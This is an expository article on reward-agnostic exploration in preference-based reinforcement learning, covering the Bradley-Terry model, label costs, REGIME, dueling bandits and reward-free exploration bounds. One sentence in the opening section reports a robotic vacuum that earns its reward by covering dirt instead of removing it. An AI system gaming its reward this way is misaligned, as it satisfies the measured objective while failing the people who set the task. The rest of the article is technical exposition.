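# Reward-agnostic exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning

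## What it means to learn from preferences without rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, improves by trial and error. In the standard setting, the environment returns a number called the reward after every action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the reward with comparisons. A person, or a program standing in for one, reports which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and the agent has to learn the task from many such answers.

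Preference-based methods do without numeric rewards because good reward functions are hard to write. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera detects no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it. They also mention medical tasks in which a patient's death should count as infinitely bad. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite penalties, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Someone who can't write a formula for good treatment or a clean floor can often still pick the better of two attempts.

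Learning from preferences instead of rewards depends on human answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. Reward-agnostic exploration is one way to use fewer of them. The agent gathers all the behaviour that people will compare before anyone answers any questions.

### A robot arm and its hidden reward

A robot arm putting a cup on a shelf can be modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the arm and cup are in a *state*, which consists of the joint angles, the cup's position and whether the gripper is closed. The agent chooses an *action*, here a motor command, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance, because the cup may slip. The run ends after a fixed number of steps, say 50, called the *horizon*, H. The record of one complete run, $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, is a *trajectory*, τ. A *policy*, π, is the rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of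 the actions, in each state. Because of this chance in how the state changes, the same policy can produce different trajectories. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the standard definitions.

Now suppose that every action in every state has a score, $r(s,a)$, high when the cup moves safely towards the shelf and low when it hits the edge. The score of a whole run is the sum over its steps, and the *value* of a policy is the average of that sum over the runs that the policy produces:

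$$r(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h), \qquad V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[\,r(\tau)\,].$$

The best policy has the highest value, and a policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is at most ε below the highest.

In preference-based learning the agent never sees r. Someone watches videos of two runs and reports which is better. That answer is a *label*, whoever gives it is the *labeller*, and r is the *hidden reward*. If run A has a hidden total of 0.9 and run B a total of 0.2, the label is only "A". It would also be "A" if the totals were 10.9 and 10.2. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out that labels can determine the reward only up to such a shift, so the usual algorithms, which build on observed reward values, generally do not carry over. The shift does no harm in the cup task, because it adds the same amount to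 every policy's value. A more serious problem is that a label on a whole run does not show which of the 50 actions made it better. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

### From single choices to long runs

If the horizon is one, the problem is a *bandit*. The robot arm picks one of K grips and the run ends. In an ordinary bandit, the agent receives a payoff for the option it chose and learns nothing about the others. In 2009, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, replaced the payoff with a noisy comparison between two options, called a duel. In one of their examples, a search engine interleaves two rankings on one page, and users' clicks indicate which ranking they prefer, even though users don't rate the results. Yue and colleagues assumed that the options have an order from best to worst and that each option beats any given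 rival with a fixed probability. Their algorithm runs duels until one option is left and uses that option from then on. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier surveyed the large literature that followed.

In a bandit problem, every option is always available, so the agent has little exploring to do beyond comparing options. By contrast, the robot arm holding the cup must find out how to reach the shelf before it can show anyone a good way of setting the cup down. Xu and colleagues describe dueling bandits as the one-state version of preference-based reinforcement learning. They say longer runs are harder because the label reflects a sum of rewards instead of a single reward, and because the agent cannot freely combine states and actions.

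Several groups worked on longer runs in the early 2010s. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried the available actions in a sample of states, followed the current policy from there, compared the outcomes, and trained a model to rank the actions. Other groups in Wirth and colleagues' survey kept a probability distribution over policies and updated it with each label, or fitted a score to hand-made features of the trajectory. Busa-Fekete and co-workers ranked whole policies against one another, which took many labels because a comparison between two policies could not be reused for any other pair.

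*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended preference-based reinforcement learning from small problems to neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the system fitted a reward function to these labels while training a policy on the current fit. With 700 labels per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were mixed. With 5,500 human labels per game, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, for which no one had a reward function, with 900 labels and less than an hour of their own time.

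### Three things "without rewards" can mean

People use the phrase for three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the weakest sense, learning without rewards means that the agent never *observes* the reward. Everyone in the field makes this claim. It is compatible with a reward existing in the labeller's head and the algorithm being devoted entirely to reconstructing it. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, the learner has no access to a reward function and tries to recover the one behind the labeller's answers.

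A stronger claim is that the algorithm never *estimates* a reward. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) treats the true reward as unknown and adjusts the policy directly from labels given by a model that processes images and text. Xu and colleagues use a hidden reward in their definitions and proofs, but their algorithm never fits one. When it has a simulator that can start from any state, it works backwards from the last step and runs a dueling bandit in each state to find the best action, given the choices it has already made for later steps.

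The strongest claim is that no reward needs to exist. Wirth and colleagues define a decision process without a reward, using only an unknown probability that the expert prefers one trajectory to another. The goal is a policy that agrees with the preferences as far as possible. This is closer to assuming a hidden reward than it sounds because, as they note, some numerical score will reproduce the expert's ordering as long as every pair of trajectories can be compared. That condition fails if the expert cares about both speed and gentleness and refuses to trade one for the other. The expert then can't rank a fast, rough run against a slow, gentle one, so no single score can represent these preferences.

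Even when a hidden reward exists, comparing runs can favour the worse policy. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a risky policy earns a hidden reward of 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest, while a steady policy earns 0.01 every time. The risky policy's value is 0.1, ten times the steady policy's, yet a labeller who never errs prefers the steady policy's run in nine comparisons out of ten. They also prove that such majority preferences can form a cycle among three policies, in which case the comparisons identify no best policy. To avoid these problems, they assume that the probability of preferring one policy grows with its advantage in value. A common assumption of this kind for single runs is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a run is a logistic function of the difference in hidden reward. Under this model, the risky policy in the example wins about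 52 per cent of the time. The labeller's mistakes help here because their frequency carries information about how large a difference in reward is, and a perfectly consistent labeller provides no such information.

In reward-agnostic exploration, the agent chooses which trajectories to record without using any labels or any estimate of the reward. The term describes only how the agent collects data, so the agent can still learn a reward afterwards. REGIME, the best-known algorithm of this kind (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024, *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*), assumes that a hidden reward exists and estimates it once the labels have been collected.

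### Four steps and the timing of the labels

Zhan and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records N pairs of trajectories, with no labels to guide it.
2. People label every pair.
3. A statistical procedure estimates the hidden reward from the pairs and the labels.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm computes a policy that scores well under the estimated reward.

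Only the labelling needs people. Engineers can rerun and tune everything else without an expert present, and many labellers can work through the pairs in parallel. If the owner of the arm later wants it to pour from the cup, labellers can reuse the same recordings and compare them with the new task in mind. The guarantee carries over only if the new hidden reward is a weighted sum of the same known features (numerical descriptions of a state and an action), so features that leave out the liquid would not be enough.

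Other methods use the same ingredients but ask for labels at a different time. Some work from an existing dataset of trajectories and never send the agent out to explore. They can still choose each question in light of earlier answers. *OPRIDE* (2026), for example, describes a method that picks the next pair from the dataset and updates its reward estimate after each answer. But these methods can only ask about behaviour that is in the dataset. If no recorded run comes near the shelf, the labeller's answers cannot reveal how they would like the cup set down. This is Zhan and colleagues' main complaint about purely offline learning, since its guarantees need data that cover good policies and it is unclear how anyone would get such data in advance.

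At the other extreme, in every round the agent acts, gets labels on what it has just done, and updates its reward estimate. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm of this type. The system of Christiano and colleagues is another, though it runs the acting, labelling and fitting in parallel. The labels cover the agent's current behaviour, which is where errors in the reward estimate do damage. But people have to stay available throughout training, and in a strict round-by-round scheme they wait while the agent collects new runs. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, cites the burden of continuous questioning as a reason to work offline, and generates the labels automatically from fixed criteria.

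Reward-agnostic exploration sits between these. The agent does go out and collect its own data, and people label the data once, afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their system that gathered all its labels at the beginning of training, and it did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated almost endlessly. They concluded that labelling has to be interwoven with training. The warning is real, but perhaps less general than they suggested. Their system starts from clips of a randomly initialised policy, and nobody had chosen those clips to cover what the agent might do later, so the reward estimate failed on behaviour it had no data about. A batch of deliberately varied trajectories might not have that gap, and most of the work on reward-agnostic exploration goes into producing such a batch.

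### Labels, runs and computation

Any comparison between these methods must measure labels, environment runs and computation separately. *Labels* are the answers people must give before the agent has an ε-optimal policy. *Environment runs* are the trajectories the agent must produce, whether or not anyone looks at them. *Computation* is the work of choosing what to record and turning the labels into a policy.

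The number of labels can be much smaller than the number of runs. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than one per cent of their agent's interactions with the environment. Wirth and colleagues observe that labels are usually harder to obtain than trajectories, because a machine can generate trajectories mostly by itself, and that many algorithms ignore this difference. Xu and colleagues count labels and environment steps separately. In their analysis with a simulator, the bound on steps is larger than the bound on labels by a factor of H, since every comparison uses two runs of up to H steps.

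Runs are easy to collect in a simulator, but Chi and colleagues list clinical trials and autonomous systems among the settings where collecting data is expensive, slow or dangerous. In those settings, a method that saves labels by exploring more may not be worth using.

Labels do not always cost much more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine. The 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage. They therefore thought that efforts to reduce the number of labels further were already reaching diminishing returns. Their labellers were non-experts who needed three to five seconds per answer, and labels would cost far more if surgeons had to watch whole operations.

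Computation is also the requirement that is easiest to overlook in a theorem, because many algorithms call an *oracle*, a subroutine that is assumed to be available. The round-by-round algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls one that solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in each round. REGIME collects all its labels at once, but first it must search N times for the pair of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that its earlier choices have not covered.

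## Choosing what the labeller compares

Before the robot arm records anything, its designers have to decide what labellers will compare: two complete runs, two short clips, or two possible next actions in the same situation. This choice strongly affects how many labels the method needs, because a predictable answer gives the learner very little information. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how much information an answer gives.

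### What one label reveals

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. For two trajectories with hidden rewards $r(\tau^1)$ and $r(\tau^0)$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^0)=\sigma\big(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

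The logistic function σ is called the *link function* because it links differences in reward to probabilities. Two equally good runs each win half the time. A run that is better by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 5 wins 99.3 per cent. These percentages also set the unit of the hidden reward. With more attentive labellers who make half as many mistakes, the reward differences become larger in these units, even though the task is the same.

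How much a label reveals about the size of a difference depends on the slope of σ:

$$\sigma'(x)=\sigma(x)\,\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{x}+e^{-x}}.$$

The slope is 1/4 for equally good runs and shrinks towards zero as the difference grows. Zhan and colleagues define κ as the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$ over the possible reward differences. If every run has a total reward between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no difference is larger than $r_{\max}$ in either direction, and the largest value occurs at the two ends of that range:

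$$\kappa = 2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}.$$

| $r_{\max}$ | How often the better run wins at that difference | κ | Labels needed to measure that difference to within about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

The last column comes from the standard approximation that n labels on one such pair give a typical error of about $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ in the estimated difference.

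Zhan and colleagues print the formula with $2r_{\max}$ in place of $r_{\max}$, which would give a κ of 22,000 at $r_{\max}=5$. The 2 looks like a mistake, because their definition covers differences only up to $r_{\max}$ and they later give the growth as $\exp(r_{\max})$. It would be correct if total rewards ran from $-r_{\max}$ to $r_{\max}$. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses that convention, with rewards between −S and S, and so reports a κ above 22,000 at S = 5.

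Near-certain answers are uninformative. Suppose one run ends with a dropped cup and has a hidden reward of 0, while two good runs have rewards of 8 and 9. Labellers prefer the first good run to the dropped cup 99.97 per cent of the time, and the second 99.99 per cent of the time. It would take tens of thousands of labels to detect the difference. If labellers compare the two good runs directly, they prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to identify it.

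A policy's value is an average over its good and bad runs, so comparing policies requires knowing how much worse it is to drop the cup, not just that it is worse. Without that magnitude, an agent can't decide whether a slightly better placement justifies a slightly higher risk of dropping the cup.

The number of labels that Zhan and colleagues prove sufficient for comparing whole trajectories grows with κ². Raising $r_{\max}$ from 5 to 10 multiplies that number by more than 20,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a batch in which most pairs are close in reward could need far fewer labels.

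Labellers also reveal the size of a difference by how quickly they answer. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, model a person as accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold, so that clear choices take less time. For rewards that are linear in known features, they show that the error of conventional preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times makes this growth polynomial. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) relies on a similar model and divides the answer by the time it took, so the signal reflects both the size and the direction of the difference. Both results depend on that model of how people decide. Sawarni and colleagues ran their experiments on images, which people can take in at a glance. With two 50-step videos, viewing time might obscure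 differences in how long people hesitate.

### Shorter clips and single actions

The simplest way to reduce $r_{\max}$ is to show the labeller shorter clips. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, a 50-step run can have a total reward of 50, so κ is about 5 × 10²¹. A five-step clip can reach only 5, so κ is about 150. *PrefMoE* (2026), which describes a way of training reward models, follows the common practice of comparing segments of trajectories and applying the Bradley-Terry model to the reward inside each segment. It also lets the annotator declare a tie. The drawback of a short clip is that the label ignores whatever happens after it ends, such as the cup falling because the arm left it on the edge of the shelf in the last frame.

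A single action is the shortest clip, but labellers have to judge it differently because one motor command has hardly any visible result. Xu and colleagues describe action comparisons as judgements about which action leads to more reward later. They also mention a version in which the labeller compares two states by the expected reward from each.

Zhan and colleagues give a precise model of action comparisons. Let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the optimal policy after that. The *advantage* $A^*_h(s,a)$ is this quantity minus what the optimal policy would collect from s. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The labeller prefers action $a^1$ to action $a^0$ with probability

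$$P(a^1 \succ a^0 \mid s,h)=\sigma\big(A^*_h(s,a^1)-A^*_h(s,a^0)\big).$$

The relevant range is now the largest advantage in absolute value, $B_{\text{adv}}$, and κ becomes $\kappa_{\text{adv}} = 2+\exp(B_{\text{adv}})+\exp(-B_{\text{adv}})$. $B_{\text{adv}}$ is never larger than $r_{\max}$ and is often much smaller, because a poor action lowers the return only slightly when the agent can recover from it. For example, an arm that moves the cup a centimetre the wrong way can move it back at the next step. If $r_{\max}$ is 10 and $B_{\text{adv}}$ is 1, κ falls from 22,000 to 5.1. The benefit disappears if a single action can lower the return as much as a whole failed run, such as opening the gripper in mid-air while it holds a glass.

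The algorithm for this model, REGIME-action, works as follows:

1. For each step h of the task, compute N pairs of policies. Each new pair maximises the expected difference between the features of the two policies' actions, in the states that the first policy reaches at step h. Directions that earlier pairs have covered poorly count for more.
2. For each pair, run the first policy until step h. In the state it has reached, draw one action from each policy, and record the state and both actions.
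3. Have people label all the recorded choices.
4. For each step, fit the advantage function by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.
5. In every state, take the action with the highest estimated advantage.

The first two steps don't use labels, so the procedure is reward-agnostic. It also doesn't need a reward estimate or a final round of reinforcement learning, because the policy comes directly from the fitted advantages.

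The guarantee requires the advantage to be a linear function of known d-dimensional features. If R bounds the length of the feature vectors and B the length of the unknown coefficient vectors, the resulting policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$N \ge \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2\,B^2R^2H^2d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 4R^2.$$

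λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable at the start, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. N is the number of labels for one step, so a 50-step task needs 50N labels. Zhan and colleagues state the theorem for known transition probabilities and say that the exploration method from their trajectory-based algorithm can handle unknown probabilities.

Requiring a linear advantage is more demanding than requiring a linear reward. The advantage depends on everything that happens after the action, so the features must summarise long-term consequences too. Advantage labels are also less reusable. If someone raises the shelf, the reward for setting a cup down gently stays the same, but the advantage of almost every movement changes.

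The theorem also assumes that people can judge an action by what the best policy would do next, and Zhan and colleagues do not test this. Suppose the arm can tilt the cup to slip it under a low shelf or take a slow detour. With the best possible control afterwards, tilting leads to a reward of 0.9 and the detour to 0.7. With clumsy control, tilting leads to 0.3 and the detour to 0.6. A labeller who has only seen clumsy robots will prefer the detour, and the learned policy will avoid a movement it could have carried out well. More labels won't fix this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the advantage under clumsy control.

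The assumption is more believable in some settings than in others. A strong chess player judges a move by assuming competent play afterwards, and a surgeon can probably judge an incision the same way. The assumption is least believable when the agent might become more skilled than anyone the labeller has watched. The actions also have to be large enough for a person to judge. A labeller can choose between gripping the handle and gripping the rim, but would struggle to choose between two torques at the elbow joint.

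The backward search of Xu and colleagues finds a policy for the later steps first, so the labeller sees what follows each action instead of having to imagine it. But that policy comes from earlier labels, so an agent that must finish exploring before it receives any labels can't use this method.

### When perfect answers identify no best policy

Whole runs spare the labeller the guesswork, but accurate labels on whole runs can still produce a cycle of majority preferences. Xu and colleagues construct one from three policies, here called A, B and C:

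| Policy | Hidden reward of its runs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 20% of runs, 0.01 in the rest | 0.208 |
| B | 0.02 in every run | 0.02 |
| C | 0.5 in 60% of runs, 0 in the rest | 0.3 |

Suppose the labeller always prefers the run with the higher reward. B then beats A in 80 per cent of comparisons, and C beats B in 60 per cent. But A beats C in 52 per cent, because A wins whenever it earns 1 and also when it earns 0.01 while C earns nothing. Each policy loses to one of the others in most comparisons, although C clearly has the highest value.

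The labeller's answers are all correct and put the individual runs in a clear order, but they don't show how far apart the runs are in value. If C's good runs were worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, every answer would stay the same, but C's value would drop to 0.18 and A would be the best policy. No number of correct answers can distinguish these two situations. This is the limiting case of the information loss that κ measures.

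Noisy labels can remove the cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards in the table, C beats A in about 52 per cent of comparisons and B in 57 per cent, while A beats B in 54 per cent, so the order now matches the values. But this result depends on the scale of the rewards. Xu and colleagues, in one of their experiments, divide reward differences by 0.001 before applying the model, which makes labels almost deterministic. A difference of 0.01 then counts as 10, and in this example the cycle returns. They list the Bradley-Terry model among those that satisfy their assumption that better policies win more often, but the example shows that the assumption can fail when the model describes single runs and the differences are large.

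*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) makes the same point more generally: under Bradley-Terry, the policy with the best guaranteed win rate can differ from the policy with the highest expected reward. Its remedy is to use the model to recover the reward differences from the labels and then maximise expected reward. REGIME, the trajectory-based algorithm, does this too, so a cycle among policies does not harm it as long as the labels are noisy enough to reveal the size of those differences. Other methods do not try to recover the hidden reward and instead look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

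### Whether the cost has to be exponential

Labels are most useful when the two options are close, so a learner that could arrange close comparisons might escape the exponential growth in κ. For online preference learning, where labels arrive during training, Xie and co-workers had conjectured in 2024 that no algorithm could. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, disproved the conjecture. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training language models on preferences.)

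Chen and colleagues study a setting in which a language model receives a prompt and produces a whole response as a single action, and labels arrive after every round. Several earlier methods draw one response from the current model and the other from a fixed reference model. Once the current model is clearly better, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer show how to improve it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, updates the reference repeatedly. It trains against one reference for a fixed number of rounds, with a bonus for policies that might often beat that reference. The resulting policy becomes the next reference, and the cycle repeats about $R_{\max}$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the width of the reward range.

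The proof has two parts. As long as a response is better than the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability, so there is no exponential factor. And while the opponent is still far below the best response, each stage gains at least a constant amount of reward, so about $R_{\max}$ stages are enough to catch up. The total number of labels for an ε-optimal policy is

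$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and d the dimension of the features that determine the preference probabilities.

The factor $R_{\max}^7$ is large even for moderate reward ranges. At $R_{\max}=10$ it is ten million, while $e^{10}$ is only about 22,000. It becomes smaller than $e^{R_{\max}}$ once $R_{\max}$ exceeds about 21, and smaller than $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is what κ² amounts to, once $R_{\max}$ exceeds about 6.6. These comparisons ignore constants, so they are a poor guide to practice.

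Chen and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human labellers. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3 per cent, only slightly above the 73.0 for XPO, which explores using a bonus on reward, and the 72.4 for a method with no exploration bonus. In a separate test of the choice of opponent, the win rate over the original model after the third round was 91.2 per cent when both responses came from the current model and 89.4 per cent when one came from the fixed reference model. This modest gap is consistent with their diagnosis.

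Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtained a sharper result for a simpler problem, the dueling bandit. The learner's regret is the sum, over T rounds, of the gap between the best option's reward and the average reward of the two it picked. Their algorithm, GINOP, chooses both options together. It looks for the pair with the highest estimated total reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two. An option has no uncertain difference from itself, so the bonus discourages identical pairs early on. As the estimates improve, both options approach the best one, where the reward difference is near zero and the slope of σ is near its maximum of 1/4. The learner meets very lopsided pairs only in the early rounds. For rewards that are linear in d features, the regret is at most

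$$\tilde{O}\big(d\sqrt{T}+\kappa d^{3}\big).$$

In earlier algorithms for the linear case, κ multiplied the $d\sqrt{T}$ term. In GINOP's bound, κ appears only in a term that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The $d\sqrt{T}$ term matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward.

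That applies only in the long run. With d = 10 and κ = 150, the second term is 150,000, and the first term exceeds it only after roughly 200 million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is probably pessimistic, since in simulations with 10 features, 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for linear rewards.

Neither result carries over directly to multi-step tasks with exploration before labelling. GINOP has no states to explore, and Chen and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. More importantly, both algorithms use early labels to steer later comparisons towards pairs with similar rewards. Reward-agnostic exploration cannot do this because it finishes before any labels are collected. REGIME may even do the opposite, because it selects pairs with very different features, which can have very different rewards.

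A fixed batch can still contain pairs of runs with similar rewards if it is varied enough. For example, eleven recorded runs could have hidden rewards of 0, 1, 2, ..., 10. Measuring the difference between the worst and the best to within about 0.5 takes 88,000 labels if people compare only those two. If they compare each run with the next one up, about 2,000 labels in total give the same precision, because every comparison is between runs that differ by 1. Without labels, however, the agent can't tell which runs are neighbours. It could record many runs from slightly different policies, which might produce a similar series of closely spaced rewards. Or the designers could relax the rule and collect labels in a few large batches, which Chen and colleagues say their algorithm would accept. Their proof and GINOP's leave open whether a strictly reward-agnostic method can avoid exponential growth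 in long tasks.

### Signs of a badly chosen comparison

A small pilot on old recordings can reveal a poor choice of what to compare before anyone pays for the main batch. Several labellers judge the same pairs, and some pairs reappear later with left and right swapped. The exploration remains reward-agnostic if the pilot's results are used only to choose between comparing runs, clips or actions.

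Nearly unanimous answers mean the differences are too large. If only one answer in a hundred goes against the majority, the Bradley-Terry difference is about 4.6, and shorter clips or closer pairs would make better use of the labellers' time. Even that one answer may be a mistake, and a labeller who presses the wrong key once in a hundred times will make every large difference look like about 4.6, whether it is really 6 or 60.

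Labellers may prefer the first run to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Such a cycle may be due to chance. If the three runs are equally good and labellers give one answer per pair, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. A cycle that persists when the comparisons are repeated many times is more serious, because no assignment of rewards to the three runs can reproduce it. Labellers may be judging speed in one pair and gentleness in another, in which case a narrower question, such as which run is gentler, may remove the cycle.

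Some inconsistency between repeats is normal. When two runs differ by 1 in total reward, two independent answers conflict 39 per cent of the time. A labeller suggests a problem by reversing an answer on pairs that everyone else finds easy, or by changing their mind about single actions much more often than about the complete runs that follow from them. The clip may be ending too early, or the labeller may be guessing about the future. Sometimes each labeller is consistent, but half of them disagree with the other half. Their pooled answers then look like a tie, although no one thinks the two runs are equally good.

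## Exploring the environment before any reward is known

A labeller can only judge runs that the agent can produce, and random motor commands rarely produce a useful one. Suppose a robot arm gets a cup onto a shelf only if it picks the right one of two movements 20 times in a row. Random choices would succeed about once in a million runs. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out that simple randomised exploration can take exponentially long for this reason, and that most algorithms used in practice still rely on it.

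Learning how the environment responds also lets REGIME choose pairs of policies by their *feature expectations*. The feature expectation of a policy, φ(π), is the average feature vector over the runs that the policy produces. It depends on the transition probabilities, such as the chance that the cup slips when the gripper closes. Given these probabilities, an agent can compute φ(π) for a policy it has never run.

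None of this needs a labeller, because whether the cup slips doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, and the arm's sensors record the outcome of every movement.

### Reaching every state that matters

Jin and colleagues gave the problem its standard form, *reward-free exploration*. The agent first records the states and actions from K runs without seeing any reward. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function, and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the recordings alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, this must work for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the results of the last.

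Their algorithm is for *tabular* environments, where the S states and A actions are few enough that the agent can count its visits to each combination separately. It works as follows:

1. For each state s and step h, invent a reward that is 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A policy's value under this reward is its probability of reaching s at that step, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to go there.
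2. Change the resulting policies so that they choose a random action once they arrive, and put them all into one pool.
3. Repeatedly draw a policy from the pool at random, run it and record the trajectory.
4. Estimate each transition probability by counting. If the gripper closed on the cup 200 times and the cup slipped 30 times, the estimate is 15 per cent.
5. When a real reward arrives, compute a good policy for it in the estimated environment.

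Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that it can ignore any state that every policy reaches at step h with probability below ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and ignoring one loses at most H in reward when the agent would have reached it, so the total expected loss is at most SH × ε/(2SH²) × H = ε/2. For every other state, a policy drawn at random from the pool reaches it and takes each action with at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability that any policy could achieve.

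With enough runs, the estimated value of every policy under every reward is then within ε of its true value. The best policy may look up to ε worse than it is, and the policy that the planner picks may look up to ε better than it is. If the planner's own error is at most ε, the chosen policy is within 3ε of the best. The number of runs is at most

$$K=\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^7S^4A}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

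Jin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ runs, so the upper and lower bounds differed only in their dependence on the horizon and in the upper bound's second term. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) narrowed this gap with an algorithm that directly reduces the error in the value estimates for all policies and rewards at once, rather than using a separate policy for each state. Ménard and co-workers later lowered the upper bound to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, then proved a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors for tabular environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step.

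Ridel and Cohen also explain why a single policy can in principle replace the whole pool. This policy maximises the sum of the logarithms of its visiting probabilities over all states, actions and steps. The logarithm drops steeply near zero, so neglecting any of them would sharply lower the sum. If any other policy's visiting probabilities are divided by this policy's, the ratios add up to at most SAH. The agent can't compute this policy exactly without knowing the transition probabilities, so Ridel and Cohen's algorithm approximates it with a sequence of invented rewards.

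### What it costs to prepare for every reward

If the agent knows the reward from the start, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough, and Chi and colleagues report that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Preparing for every reward therefore takes S times as many runs.

The extra factor arises because the agent has to know more about each action. With a known reward, it mainly needs one number, the average value of the states that the action leads to. If the reward can be anything, the agent needs the whole distribution over next states, which is about S numbers, because a reward chosen later might favor exactly the states whose probability it has overestimated. Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from environments in which one state leads to many others with almost equal probabilities.

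*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the agent receives a list of M rewards in advance and must find a good policy for each under a shared transition model. Before each run, the algorithm draws a reward from the list and follows an optimistic policy for it. It becomes more likely to draw rewards with a large gap between the optimistic and cautious value estimates. Learning for the whole list requires only a factor of log M more exploration than learning for a single reward.

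In another version, the reward comes from a small fixed class, but the agent sees it only after exploring. Ridel and Cohen call this "reward-agnostic exploration". Zhan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any collection of trajectories without labels or reward estimates. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that here too, the main term of the bound matches the number of samples needed for one known reward.

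The table applies these bounds to a small environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. The target is ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and the figures omit constants and all logarithms except log M.

| What the agent knows while exploring | Bound on runs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The one reward that matters | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 400,000 |
| A list of 1,000 rewards | $SAH^3\log M/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.8 million |
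| Only that the reward is from a small fixed class | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2+S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$ | 400 million |
| Nothing about the reward | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 40 million |

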